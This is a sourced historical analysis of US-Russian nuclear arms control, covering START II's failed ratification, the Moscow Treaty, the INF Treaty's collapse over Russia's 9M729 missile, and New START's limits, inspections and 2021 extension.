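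In January 1992, Bush proposed a ban on land-based MIRVs. According to NTI, Yeltsin replied the next day with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and, reportedly, a MIRV ban that also covered submarine missiles. The final treaty banned MIRVs only on land-based missiles and set a higher ceiling than Yeltsin wanted.

### Why many Russians thought it unequal

START II let a party "download" a missile, which means removing some of its warheads and keeping the missile. A party could usually remove at most four warheads from each missile, with an exception for 105 Russian SS-19s.

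| Missile | Warheads | What START II allowed | Warheads left on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 3 | Remove two | 1 |
| Peacekeeper (US, land) | 10 | Retire the missile | None |
| Trident (US, submarine) | 8 | Remove up to four | 4 to 8 |
| SS-18 (Russia, land) | 10 | Destroy the missile | None |
| SS-24 (Russia, land) | 10 | Retire the missile | None |
| SS-19 (Russia, land) | 6 | Remove five, on up to 105 missiles | 1 |

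A ten-warhead missile with four warheads removed still has six, so the MIRV ban required its elimination. Suppose the United States has a hundred Minuteman IIIs carrying 300 warheads, and Russia has a hundred SS-18s carrying 1,000. After downloading, the United States has a hundred legal missiles and 200 warheads in storage, which it could later put back. Russia could store its warheads too, because the treaty did not require anyone to destroy them, but it would have no missiles left to put them on.

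Russia had 154 SS-18 silos, enough for 1,540 warheads. START II let it convert 90 of them for single-warhead missiles and required it to destroy the rest, leaving room for at most 90 warheads, and only after Russia had built 90 new missiles. Lev Rokhlin, who then chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 extra single-warhead missiles to reach the treaty's ceiling. He put the cost at $40 billion to $50 billion with silos and infrastructure, or roughly $75 million per missile. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* also reports a lower projection, in which old missiles and submarines would wear out and leave Russia with about 1,500 warheads by 2010. That is 1,500 to 2,000 below START II's range, so Rokhlin must have assumed that a much larger share of the old force would survive.

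Two other critics, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, calculated that the United States could keep 2,000 removed warheads ready to go back on its missiles, which would make 5,500 with the 3,500 deployed. American plans gave them some grounds for worry. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), in *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk*, list 2,500 warheads that the United States meant to hold as a "hedge" in case Russia returned to its Cold War posture, and another 2,500 in reserve.

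The treaty required the United States to cut more warheads than Russia, though. In July 1998 the United States had 7,982 warheads and Russia had 6,674, according to figures Pikayev published that December, so the United States would have had to remove about 1,300 more to get down to 3,500. The Russian complaint was about which weapons had to go, what it would cost to replace them, and how easily the United States could reverse its cuts.

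Yeltsin's officials accepted that some terms favoured the United States but argued that rejecting the treaty would be worse. They expected Russia's forces to shrink with or without it, and *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II* (1999) makes the same forecast. If Russia fell to 1,500 warheads while the United States stayed at the START I level of 6,000, the American advantage would be four to one. START II would reduce it to 2.3 to one, and a later treaty could reduce it further. This was the strongest argument for ratification, and it persuaded many deputies who disliked the terms.

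Opponents replied that Russia could avoid falling so far if it kept its MIRVs. It could extend the service lives of its SS-18s and put three warheads on each of its new SS-27 missiles. They had no good answer for how Russia would replace the SS-18, which was built at a factory in Ukraine, but they were partly right about extending its life. After START II collapsed, Russia planned to keep 138 SS-18s until at least 2015, as Woolf notes, and those alone could carry 1,380 warheads. The MIRV ban would therefore have required Russia to give up weapons that it was able to keep in service.

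### The Senate's vote and the repairs of 1997

The Senate was slow too. It waited until START I entered into force in December 1994, then spent much of 1995 in a dispute with President Clinton over reorganising the State Department. NTI's summary dates the Senate's vote to 26 September 1996, but the Congressional Record prints the roll call under 26 January 1996, with 87 senators in favour and 4 against. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, voted against the treaty.

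The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-10* recommended six conditions and seven declarations. The final resolution required the president to get the Senate's approval before cutting forces below START I levels while START II was not in force. Later defence laws required the United States to stay at those levels. Supporters thought this would give Russia a reason to ratify, since it could not get American reductions any other way.

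Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma in June 1995. When US Defense Secretary William Perry argued for it there in October 1996, deputies received him coolly. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) identifies three main Russian objections: cost, American missile defences, and NATO's plan to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. It also points out that Soviet leaders had not needed to worry about their legislature, while Yeltsin faced a Duma that his opponents controlled.

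Clinton and Yeltsin tried to deal with these objections at Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to move the deadline for reductions from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007, when many of the Russian missiles would have reached the end of their service lives anyway. They also set a target of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads for a START III treaty, so that Russia could match the United States without building hundreds of new missiles. They did not resolve their disagreement over NATO.

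The two countries' foreign ministers signed the extension as a protocol to START II on 26 September 1997. In accompanying letters, both governments promised to deactivate the missiles due for elimination by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads. Russia added that it expected START III to be in force well before then. The United States acknowledged this statement without agreeing to it, and refused to open formal START III talks until START II took effect. Russian critics therefore had reason to fear that Russia would give up its MIRVs and never get START III.

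### Where missile defence came in

The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences against strategic missiles. A 1974 protocol allowed each side one site with no more than 100 interceptors. Russia kept its site around Moscow, and the United States closed its site in North Dakota in 1975.

Russian concern about such defences grew as Russia's forces aged. If each interceptor stopped one warhead, 100 interceptors could stop at most 3 percent of a 3,500-warhead attack. Yuri Maslyukov, a leading Communist, warned in 1998 that Russia might have only 300 warheads left by 2010, in which case the same interceptors could stop a third. Most projections were far higher than his, but START II would also take away MIRVed missiles, the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence.

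The ABM Treaty did not limit "theatre" defences against shorter-range missiles, as long as nobody gave them the ability to stop strategic missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty never defined. After Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States began developing faster theatre interceptors and wanted a clear line between theatre and strategic defences. It proposed counting an interceptor as strategic only if it had shown it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second, while Russia wanted the threshold set at 3.

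Two Agreed Statements, signed on the same day as the START II protocol, were a compromise. A system was exempt from the ABM Treaty if its interceptors flew at no more than 3 kilometres per second and its test targets flew at no more than 5, with a range under 3,500 kilometres. For systems with faster interceptors, the parties agreed to the same limits on test targets and banned interceptors in space. But they did not settle whether the ABM Treaty covered these faster systems, so each government would decide whether its own complied.

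A separate memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. It became the riskiest of the texts to put before the Senate. Helms and other conservative Republicans argued that the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and that only Senate approval of the memorandum could revive it. If a third of the Senate voted against the memorandum, Helms and his allies could claim that the United States was free to build whatever missile defences it liked.

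### Real objections and leverage

Yeltsin resubmitted START II with its protocol in April 1998. That month he also forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by ignoring his priorities. The organisers of a briefing on the treaty that June expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came. Those who stayed away probably did not consider START II a mortal danger to Russia.

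The treaty's prospects improved in the autumn, when Communists joined the cabinet and Maslyukov, now first deputy prime minister, lobbied for ratification. Pikayev expected a vote on 18 or 25 December. The Communists had already put off a debate that month because they wanted a law on financing the nuclear forces first. After the air strikes on Iraq began, the Duma condemned them on 17 December by 394 votes to 1 and stopped work on START II. It resumed work on 16 March 1999 and scheduled a debate for 2 April (Pikayev, 1999, *START II As A Victim Of Sexual Scandal In Moscow*). Then NATO attacked Yugoslavia, and on 27 March the Duma voted 366 to 4 to ask for the ratification bill to be temporarily withdrawn (Acronym Institute, 1999).

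In December 1999, Defence Minister Igor Sergeyev went to parliament to plead for a vote on START II before the end of the year, but the Duma postponed it (Nilsen, 1999). There was no new bombing campaign to protest against at the time, so domestic politics must explain part of the delay.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, Communist and nationalist deputies held up the treaty to put pressure on the United States over whatever crisis was current. Washington made this easier by showing how much it wanted ratification. In May 1998, Clinton tied the date of his next Moscow summit to progress on START II. Some American lawmakers and officials also applied pressure. Senator Richard Lugar told the Duma that American money for dismantling Russian weapons would stop without ratification, and Congress was considering sanctions on Russian firms that sold missile technology to Iran. Foreign Minister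 Yevgeny Primakov warned that the sanctions would hurt the treaty.

The ratification law that the Duma eventually passed helps show which objections were serious. It does not mention Iraq or Yugoslavia. It addresses NATO enlargement only narrowly, by allowing Russia to leave START II if NATO put nuclear weapons on the territory of its new members. US officials had dismissed the link to NATO as a bid for leverage, and the fact that the Duma settled for so little suggests they were mostly right. By contrast, the law requires the government to fund the nuclear forces reliably and makes the treaty depend on the missile-defence agreements. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives the full text in English.

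Yeltsin himself was one reason the Duma had resisted ratifying the treaty. He resigned in the same month as the elections that weakened the Communists and gave Putin a majority, so it is impossible to tell how much of the Duma's later support for ratification came from his departure and how much from the new deputies.

### Approval with conditions

In a closed session on 14 April 2000, Putin told the Duma that the new 2007 deadline matched Russia's timetable for retiring old missiles, and that replacing the Ukrainian-built ones would be prohibitively expensive. He promised that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would withdraw from START II and from the whole system of treaties on strategic and conventional weapons. The Duma approved START II that day. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reports that the upper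 house followed by 122 votes to 15 and that Putin signed the law on 4 May. Some Russian politicians liked the contrast with the US Senate, which had rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests six months earlier.

Article 9 of the law kept START II from taking effect, because it required the United States first to ratify the protocol, the succession memorandum, both Agreed Statements on missile defence and a related agreement on confidence-building. Article 2 listed events that would entitle Russia to leave the treaty afterwards, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Article 4 required the president to consult parliament about START II's future if there was no START III by the end of 2003.

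Even without Article 9, the Senate would have had to vote again. It had approved the 1993 text, while the Duma had approved that text together with the 1997 protocol. As Woolf and Goldman (2001) put it in *Arms Control After START II*, the two countries had approved two different treaties. The protocol only changed dates and would probably have passed the Senate on its own. But approving the protocol alone would not have satisfied Article 9, so the Duma would have had to amend its law.

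Clinton could instead have sent the Senate all the 1997 agreements together, hoping that senators who wanted START II would accept the rest. If they refused, he would lose START II and strengthen the claim that the ABM Treaty was dead. His other option was a "grand bargain", in which the United States would accept deeper cuts in START III and Russia would allow a small missile-defence site in Alaska. Putin wanted a ceiling of 1,500 warheads, but American military leaders resisted going below 2,000. Helms said that any modified ABM Treaty from Clinton would be "dead on arrival" in his committee, and more than twenty senators vowed to block any deal that permitted only limited defences. Clinton left office without sending the Senate either the 1997 agreements or a new deal.

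If the Duma had voted on START II in December 1998, the treaty would most likely have reached the same deadlock sixteen months earlier. Bunn and Rhinelander were predicting in 1997 that Senate Republicans would block the ABM agreements, and the Duma's draft law of December 1998 already made START II conditional on them. Woolf and Goldman, however, think the package might have passed in 1997 or 1998, when Senate support for START II was stronger and support for missile defence weaker. If so, the bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia did real damage by delaying the Duma's vote until 2000.

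The linkage also rested on an overestimate of START II's value to the United States. Putin's government argued that Washington would keep the ABM Treaty rather than lose START II. That threat might have worked in 1993, when the MIRV ban would have removed a large and threatening Russian force. By 2000 that force was wearing out without a treaty, and Woolf and Goldman conclude that START II had become militarily more important to Russia than to the United States.

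### The end of the ABM Treaty and of START II

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and did not act on the 1997 agreements. His administration considered the ABM Treaty out of date and asked Russia to agree to set it aside. Russia refused, so on 13 December 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

On 14 June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, citing the American withdrawal and the American failure to complete ratification. The treaty had already been stuck for two years when the withdrawal ended any remaining hope for it. Two days before the United States announced the withdrawal, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had said that Russia would not carry out the reductions because the United States had not ratified the full package.

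Putin did not carry out his larger threat. Russia stayed in START I, and Putin had signed a new agreement with Bush three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. The United States took all 50 of its Peacekeeper missiles out of service by September 2005 because it no longer needed them, though it kept their silos.

### The Moscow Treaty

The new agreement was the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, of 24 May 2002. It committed each side to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Bush had wanted no treaty and suggested that a handshake would do. Putin wanted a binding text, and Helms and Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, demanded that Bush submit any agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Woolf concludes that Russia prevailed on the agreement's form and the United States on its content.

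In negotiating the 2002 Moscow Treaty, Russia asked for counting rules, the destruction of surplus missiles and stored warheads, and a statement that American defences would not threaten its forces, but got none of these. The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, which excluded, for example, those that submarines under overhaul could carry. Counting every warhead its launchers could carry would have brought the planned American force to nearly 4,000. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which was due to expire in 2009, three years before the new limits applied.

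This was a mixed result for the Russians who had thought START II unequal. Russia kept its land-based MIRVs, but the United States could now store as many removed warheads as it liked and keep the missiles that could carry them, the same advantage the Duma had complained about in the 1990s.

The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003. The Duma postponed its vote that month in protest at the American war in Iraq, then approved the treaty on 14 May. This time the Duma supported the president and set no condition that depended on the Senate, and the protest delayed its approval by two months. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003 and lasted until New START replaced it in February 2011.

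## The INF Treaty: a disputed missile and a withdrawal, 1987–2019

Unlike START II, the INF Treaty took effect quickly, less than six months after President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed every missile they had agreed to destroy. The treaty failed much later, after the United States accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned and the two governments could not agree on how far that missile could fly.

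### What the treaty banned and how inspections worked

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and European leaders feared that Washington would not risk its own cities to defend theirs. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983, and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give them up. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived, but in 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban. Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*, attributes his acceptance partly to the American Pershing II, which could have reached Moscow within eight minutes.

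The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it had no expiry date. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* lists the total as 2,692. Missiles of the same range remained legal on ships and aircraft, and the parties could test those missiles on land if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing.

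The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance it had flown in a test. Senators noticed in 1988 that this left a gap, because a missile that had once flown more than 5,500 kilometres would count as strategic, and so fall outside the treaty, even if every later test was much shorter. Maynard Glitman, the treaty's chief American negotiator, confirmed this. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which is hard to observe because a cruise missile can change direction in flight and come down with fuel left.

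The two sides carried out 851 inspections between 1988 and 2001, according to Meier, and American teams made about 60 percent of them. Inspectors checked declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent watch on one assembly plant in each country. They could visit only the kinds of site that the treaty designated, and neither side could demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site that the other had not declared. The inspections stopped in 2001 because the drafters had assumed inspections would be unnecessary once the missiles were gone.

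### The 9M729

Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave the fullest public version of the American case in November 2018 (ODNI, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). He said that Russia had secretly begun developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. By his account, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for short-range missiles. Together, the tests showed that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres and be launched from a vehicle on land, a combination the treaty banned.

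Testing began in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, briefed NATO in January 2014 and publicly declared a violation that July. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet at first to protect New START in the Senate. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, replied that for some time the United States had not known that the missile was for ground launch. Coats's account supports her, since splitting the tests in this way would have caused that uncertainty.

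American satellites and other sensors could detect launches and track how far each missile flew. But no single flight was a clear violation, so the United States had to show that the long flights and the mobile launches involved the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) suggested this was one reason the Obama administration never produced a "smoking gun". The administration was also reluctant to publish its data. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but according to Coats, Russian officials kept asking for more to work out how the United States had caught them.

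For years Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. On 29 November 2017, a National Security Council official named the 9M729 in a public speech, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that its range was banned. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in 2018 that it was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system, and that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. The test proved little, because a cruise missile can be flown short of its full range. Russia would not answer questions about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher.

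The American accusation was probably correct, although nobody outside the governments concerned can check the evidence. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States had named it, and never explained the long flights.

### Two commission meetings and a display

The treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, was the obvious place to pursue the matter, and either party could convene it at any time. It had last met in October 2003, according to a State Department report cited in *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019). The United States did not call a meeting until October 2016, more than three years after first complaining to Russia. The meeting that November did not settle the dispute, and Russia deployed the missile in December. At a second meeting, in December 2017, the delegations agreed that the treaty still mattered and that they would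 work to preserve it. Russia again denied having tested the 9M729 to a banned range.

In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach 500 kilometres. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia held a display for the press and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. According to PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019), Russia showed launchers, canisters and drawings but not the missile itself. Russian officers said that the 9M729 was longer than an older, legal missile only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance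 system.

Their technical objection was sound, because looking at a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. Meier had pointed out a year earlier that no arms control treaty contained an agreed procedure for measuring range. But the objection applied to almost any inspection, so Washington would accept no remedy except for Russia to destroy a missile that Russia insisted was legal. *Statement on the INF Treaty* (Vaddi and Perkovich, 2019) quotes James Acton, who gave Russia most of the blame for the collapse and charged the United States with the "smaller sin" of not exploring creative ways to save the treaty.

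### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia's most serious counter-charge concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the US Navy's missile-defence system that began operating in Romania in May 2016. Aegis Ashore uses the Mk 41 launcher, which on warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that putting this launcher on land made it a banned cruise-missile launcher. The United States replied that the Mk 41 had never launched a ground-launched cruise missile, and that the version in Romania lacked the software and fire-control hardware to do so.

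The Congressional Research Service found the American position consistent with the treaty's definitions, but noted that, unlike earlier agreements, the INF Treaty did not require visible differences between similar systems with different purposes. Russia therefore had to take Washington's word for what the launchers could do, much as Washington would have had to take Moscow's word about the 9M729. On 19 August 2019, less than three weeks after the treaty ended, the Pentagon announced that it had fired a cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on land. The launcher was reportedly an Mk 41 (Arms Control Association, *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*, 2019). The test made Russia's concern look more plausible, though it did not prove anything about the equipment in Romania.

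Russia also objected to the target missiles the United States used in missile-defence tests. One of them, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. American officials answered that the treaty allowed old booster stages in research and that these targets had never carried weapons.

Russia's last charge was that American armed drones violated the treaty. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which fits many drones fairly well. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return after releasing their weapons. Russia's argument had some basis in the treaty's wording but was weak given the treaty's purpose.

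The United States was reportedly already rebutting Russia's complaint about the Hera in 2001, so at least one of the three complaints came before the United States confronted Russia. Anderson and Nelson, however, dismiss all three as claims that emerged only afterward. Russia did press its charges much harder after the American finding of 2014.

### Withdrawal and the allies

In December 2017 the Trump administration, still trying to save the treaty, announced a strategy of further diplomacy, economic measures against the companies that made the 9M729, and research on an American missile of the same class, which the treaty permitted as long as nobody flight-tested the missile. Ten months later Trump said the United States would withdraw.

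| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces that the United States will leave the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declares Russia in material breach and gives it 60 days to comply |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice of withdrawal; Russia suspends its own obligations |
| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

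The United States suspended its treaty obligations as a remedy for Russia's breach and was immediately free to test banned missiles. It withdrew on a separate legal ground, the treaty's supreme-interests clause.

Trump's announcement surprised several European allies. Earlier that month NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, had said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". Germany lobbied for more time for diplomacy. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers stated for the first time that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and in February the alliance said that Russia would bear sole responsibility for the treaty's end. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, also wanted Russia to destroy the missile but ruled out new American nuclear missiles in Europe. When the withdrawal took effect, he said Europe was "losing part of its security".

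European governments had asked for American missiles in 1979 to counter the SS-20, but none did so in response to the 9M729. In June 2019, NATO confirmed that it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Anderson and Nelson explain that most European allies saw the 9M729 more as a compliance problem than as a new military threat.

### Why the treaty ended

Russian cheating is the simplest explanation for the American withdrawal, but it does not explain the timing. Without it, the United States would have had no breach to cite and little allied support. Russia could have left lawfully with six months' notice. Coats thought it stayed to keep the United States bound while Russia built its own force, which is plausible because an open withdrawal would have freed American missile developers immediately. Yet the United States had declared the violation in 2014 and stayed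 in the treaty for another five years. In early 2017 James Mattis, about to become Trump's Defense Secretary, told senators that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

Russia had wanted to escape the ban for some time. By March 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out the Pentagon about withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. In 2007 President Putin complained that countries such as Iran, India, Pakistan and North Korea could have these missiles, while only Russia and the United States could not. The ban was less of a disadvantage to the United States, because no country with such missiles was close enough to threaten it directly. Russia asked whether the United States would end the treaty jointly. The United States declined, but that October the two governments invited other states to join the ban, and none did.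 As Meier notes, a country with intermediate-range missiles but no intercontinental ones would have given up more than the countries that had both.

This complaint was reasonable, but it does not explain very well where Russia deployed the missiles. The Arms Control Association said in 2019 that about 50 of them were in western Russia, and an American general told Congress in 2017 that Russia had deployed them to threaten NATO facilities. Russia also had reasons to want such weapons in Europe. In 2007 Putin threatened to leave the treaty so that he could target planned American missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic.

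The United States eventually had a similar complaint about China's missiles. China was never a party to the treaty, and by 2017 it had six types of shorter-range ballistic missile and four of intermediate range. Chinese state media called one of these, the DF-26, an "aircraft carrier killer". Trump cited China as well as Russia when he announced the withdrawal. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to deploy conventional intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

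China probably explains why the United States left the treaty instead of responding to Russia's 9M729 missile in another way. If Russia had been the only concern, Washington could have sent more air- and sea-launched missiles to Europe, which the treaty allowed and which George Perkovich recommended if Russia refused to comply. But China alone was not a sufficient reason to leave, since it had deployed missiles of this class by 1999 and the United States had stayed in the treaty anyway. Once Russia was cheating, the treaty restrained the United States but neither of its two main rivals.

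Anderson and Nelson put more weight on the treaty's design. It was meant to be permanent, but it had no regular review, no way of adapting to new weapons, and a commission that met only on request. They recommend periodic reviews, like the five-yearly conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, at which the parties could widen or narrow a ban. Such reviews probably would not have solved Russia's problem with its neighbours. Russia raised that problem openly in 2007, but the United States would not give up the treaty and China would not join it, and a review conference would have met the same refusals.

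Their criticism of how the United States handled the dispute is more convincing. They think years of quiet talks outside the commission may have led Moscow to believe Washington was reluctant to impose consequences. Until Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, more than three years after the first complaint, it could have backed down by ending a test programme. After that, it would have had to disband combat units. Part of the fault lay with American officials rather than the treaty, which had let them call a commission meeting from the start.

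### Would inspections after 2001 have helped?

Extending the old inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729. As Meier points out, their procedures were designed for the missiles that existed in 1987 and the places where the two sides had deployed and tested them. The right to demand challenge inspections would have been more useful. In the early years of testing, the United States did not know whether the missile was meant for ships or for ground launch, and it might have found out by inspecting a mobile launcher closely. It could then have confronted Russia well before 2013. If Russia had refused access, that would itself have been a violation, which the allies could have judged without relying on secret American intelligence.

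Inspectors would still have struggled to establish the missile's range, because they would have needed to know its weight and how much fuel it carried, and Russia might not have let them measure either. Inspections would also not have limited the missiles of China or Russia's other neighbours. They would have made cheating riskier and might have deterred it, but a Russian government that wanted the missile badly enough could then have withdrawn openly. The treaty would still have ended, though without the argument over who had broken it.

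### After the treaty

Putin declared in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles with ranges the treaty had banned in any region until American ones appeared there. Since Russia did not admit that the 9M729 was such a missile, this moratorium would have left the disputed weapons where they were. In December 2021 Russia proposed instead that neither country place such missiles within range of the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

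In the summer of 2024 the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, and Putin threatened to drop the moratorium, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). That November Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried inert projectiles, but it can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, according to Lewis's *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (2025).

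The US government says that Russia developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26. In testing the RS-26, Russia used the gap in the treaty that senators had noticed in 1988. It flew the missile about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, which made it an intercontinental missile under the treaty's rules, and then tested it twice to only 2,050 kilometres. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation.

On 4 August 2025 Russia formally ended its moratorium. Its foreign ministry cited American plans to station Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). In December 2025 Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as the likely site for an Oreshnik deployment. By September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief was saying that units of an Oreshnik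 brigade were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus* (2026). Belarus's foreign minister called hosting the missile a forced response to military build-ups in the European Union, in an interview reported by Lenta.ru in *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence expects Russia to test a new ballistic missile with a range of 800 kilometres, according to Heins's *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range* (2026).

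## New START: from ratification to expiry, 2010–2026

When the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, New START became the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Both countries had met its limits on time, in February 2018. But the treaty allowed only one extension, so it could not last beyond 5 February 2026. Both governments knew for years that they would need a successor, but they never began to negotiate one.

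### Three limits and eighteen inspections a year

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010. The table compares the treaty's limits with the forces Russia last declared and those the United States published the following spring, as given in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

| What the treaty counted | Limit for each side | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
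|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas SALT II had treated every launcher of a type alike. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The limit of 800 included empty launchers, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of them for a breakout.

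Counting actual warheads was more accurate than SALT II's rule, but satellites could not do it alone. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed, in total and at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. Each side could also make eighteen on-site inspections a year. By February 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

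Up to ten of the eighteen inspections could check warheads. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, one random check would have had a 10 percent chance of exposing this, and ten would have had about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, ten checks would have had about a 10 percent chance. The system was therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but much weaker against cheating on a few missiles.

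### What the Senate wanted in return

Obama needed the votes of at least seven Republicans to get New START through the Senate in December 2010. Their main demand was money, and the administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. It also committed to modernising the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, but Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the bargaining over the money, voted against it.

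This resembled Carter's promises of new missiles to win votes for SALT II, but it contradicted the treaty less. New START limited how many weapons each side could deploy but let both replace old ones, and the Pentagon could plan the replacements knowing how large the Russian force would be. The programme has continued after the treaty's expiry. *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts its cost at about $1 trillion over the next decade and describes most of the projects as late and over budget.

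One condition of the Senate's consent required the administration to report every January on whether Russia was complying, so the United States had to give a public verdict once inspections stopped. The Senate also wanted talks on Russia's non-strategic nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all sought limits on these weapons without success. In 2026, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, still described such limits as a promise to the Senate.

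### China and the extension of 2021

New START's original ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. During 2020 the Trump administration held several meetings with Russia and tried to bring in China, which declined. Late that year the administration offered Russia a short extension in exchange for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia rejected the package, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years.

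Republicans in Congress later called Biden's extension of New START naive. It did use up the only extension the treaty allowed, and Biden got nothing new in return. But without it, the limits would have ended in 2021 with no replacement, and Trump's conditions had already failed to produce one.

The two governments then opened a Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for later negotiations. The United States wanted to discuss all Russian nuclear weapons, while Russia wanted the agenda to include American missile defences, non-nuclear weapons and outer space. The two sides were already far apart before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which led the United States to break off the dialogue after three meetings.

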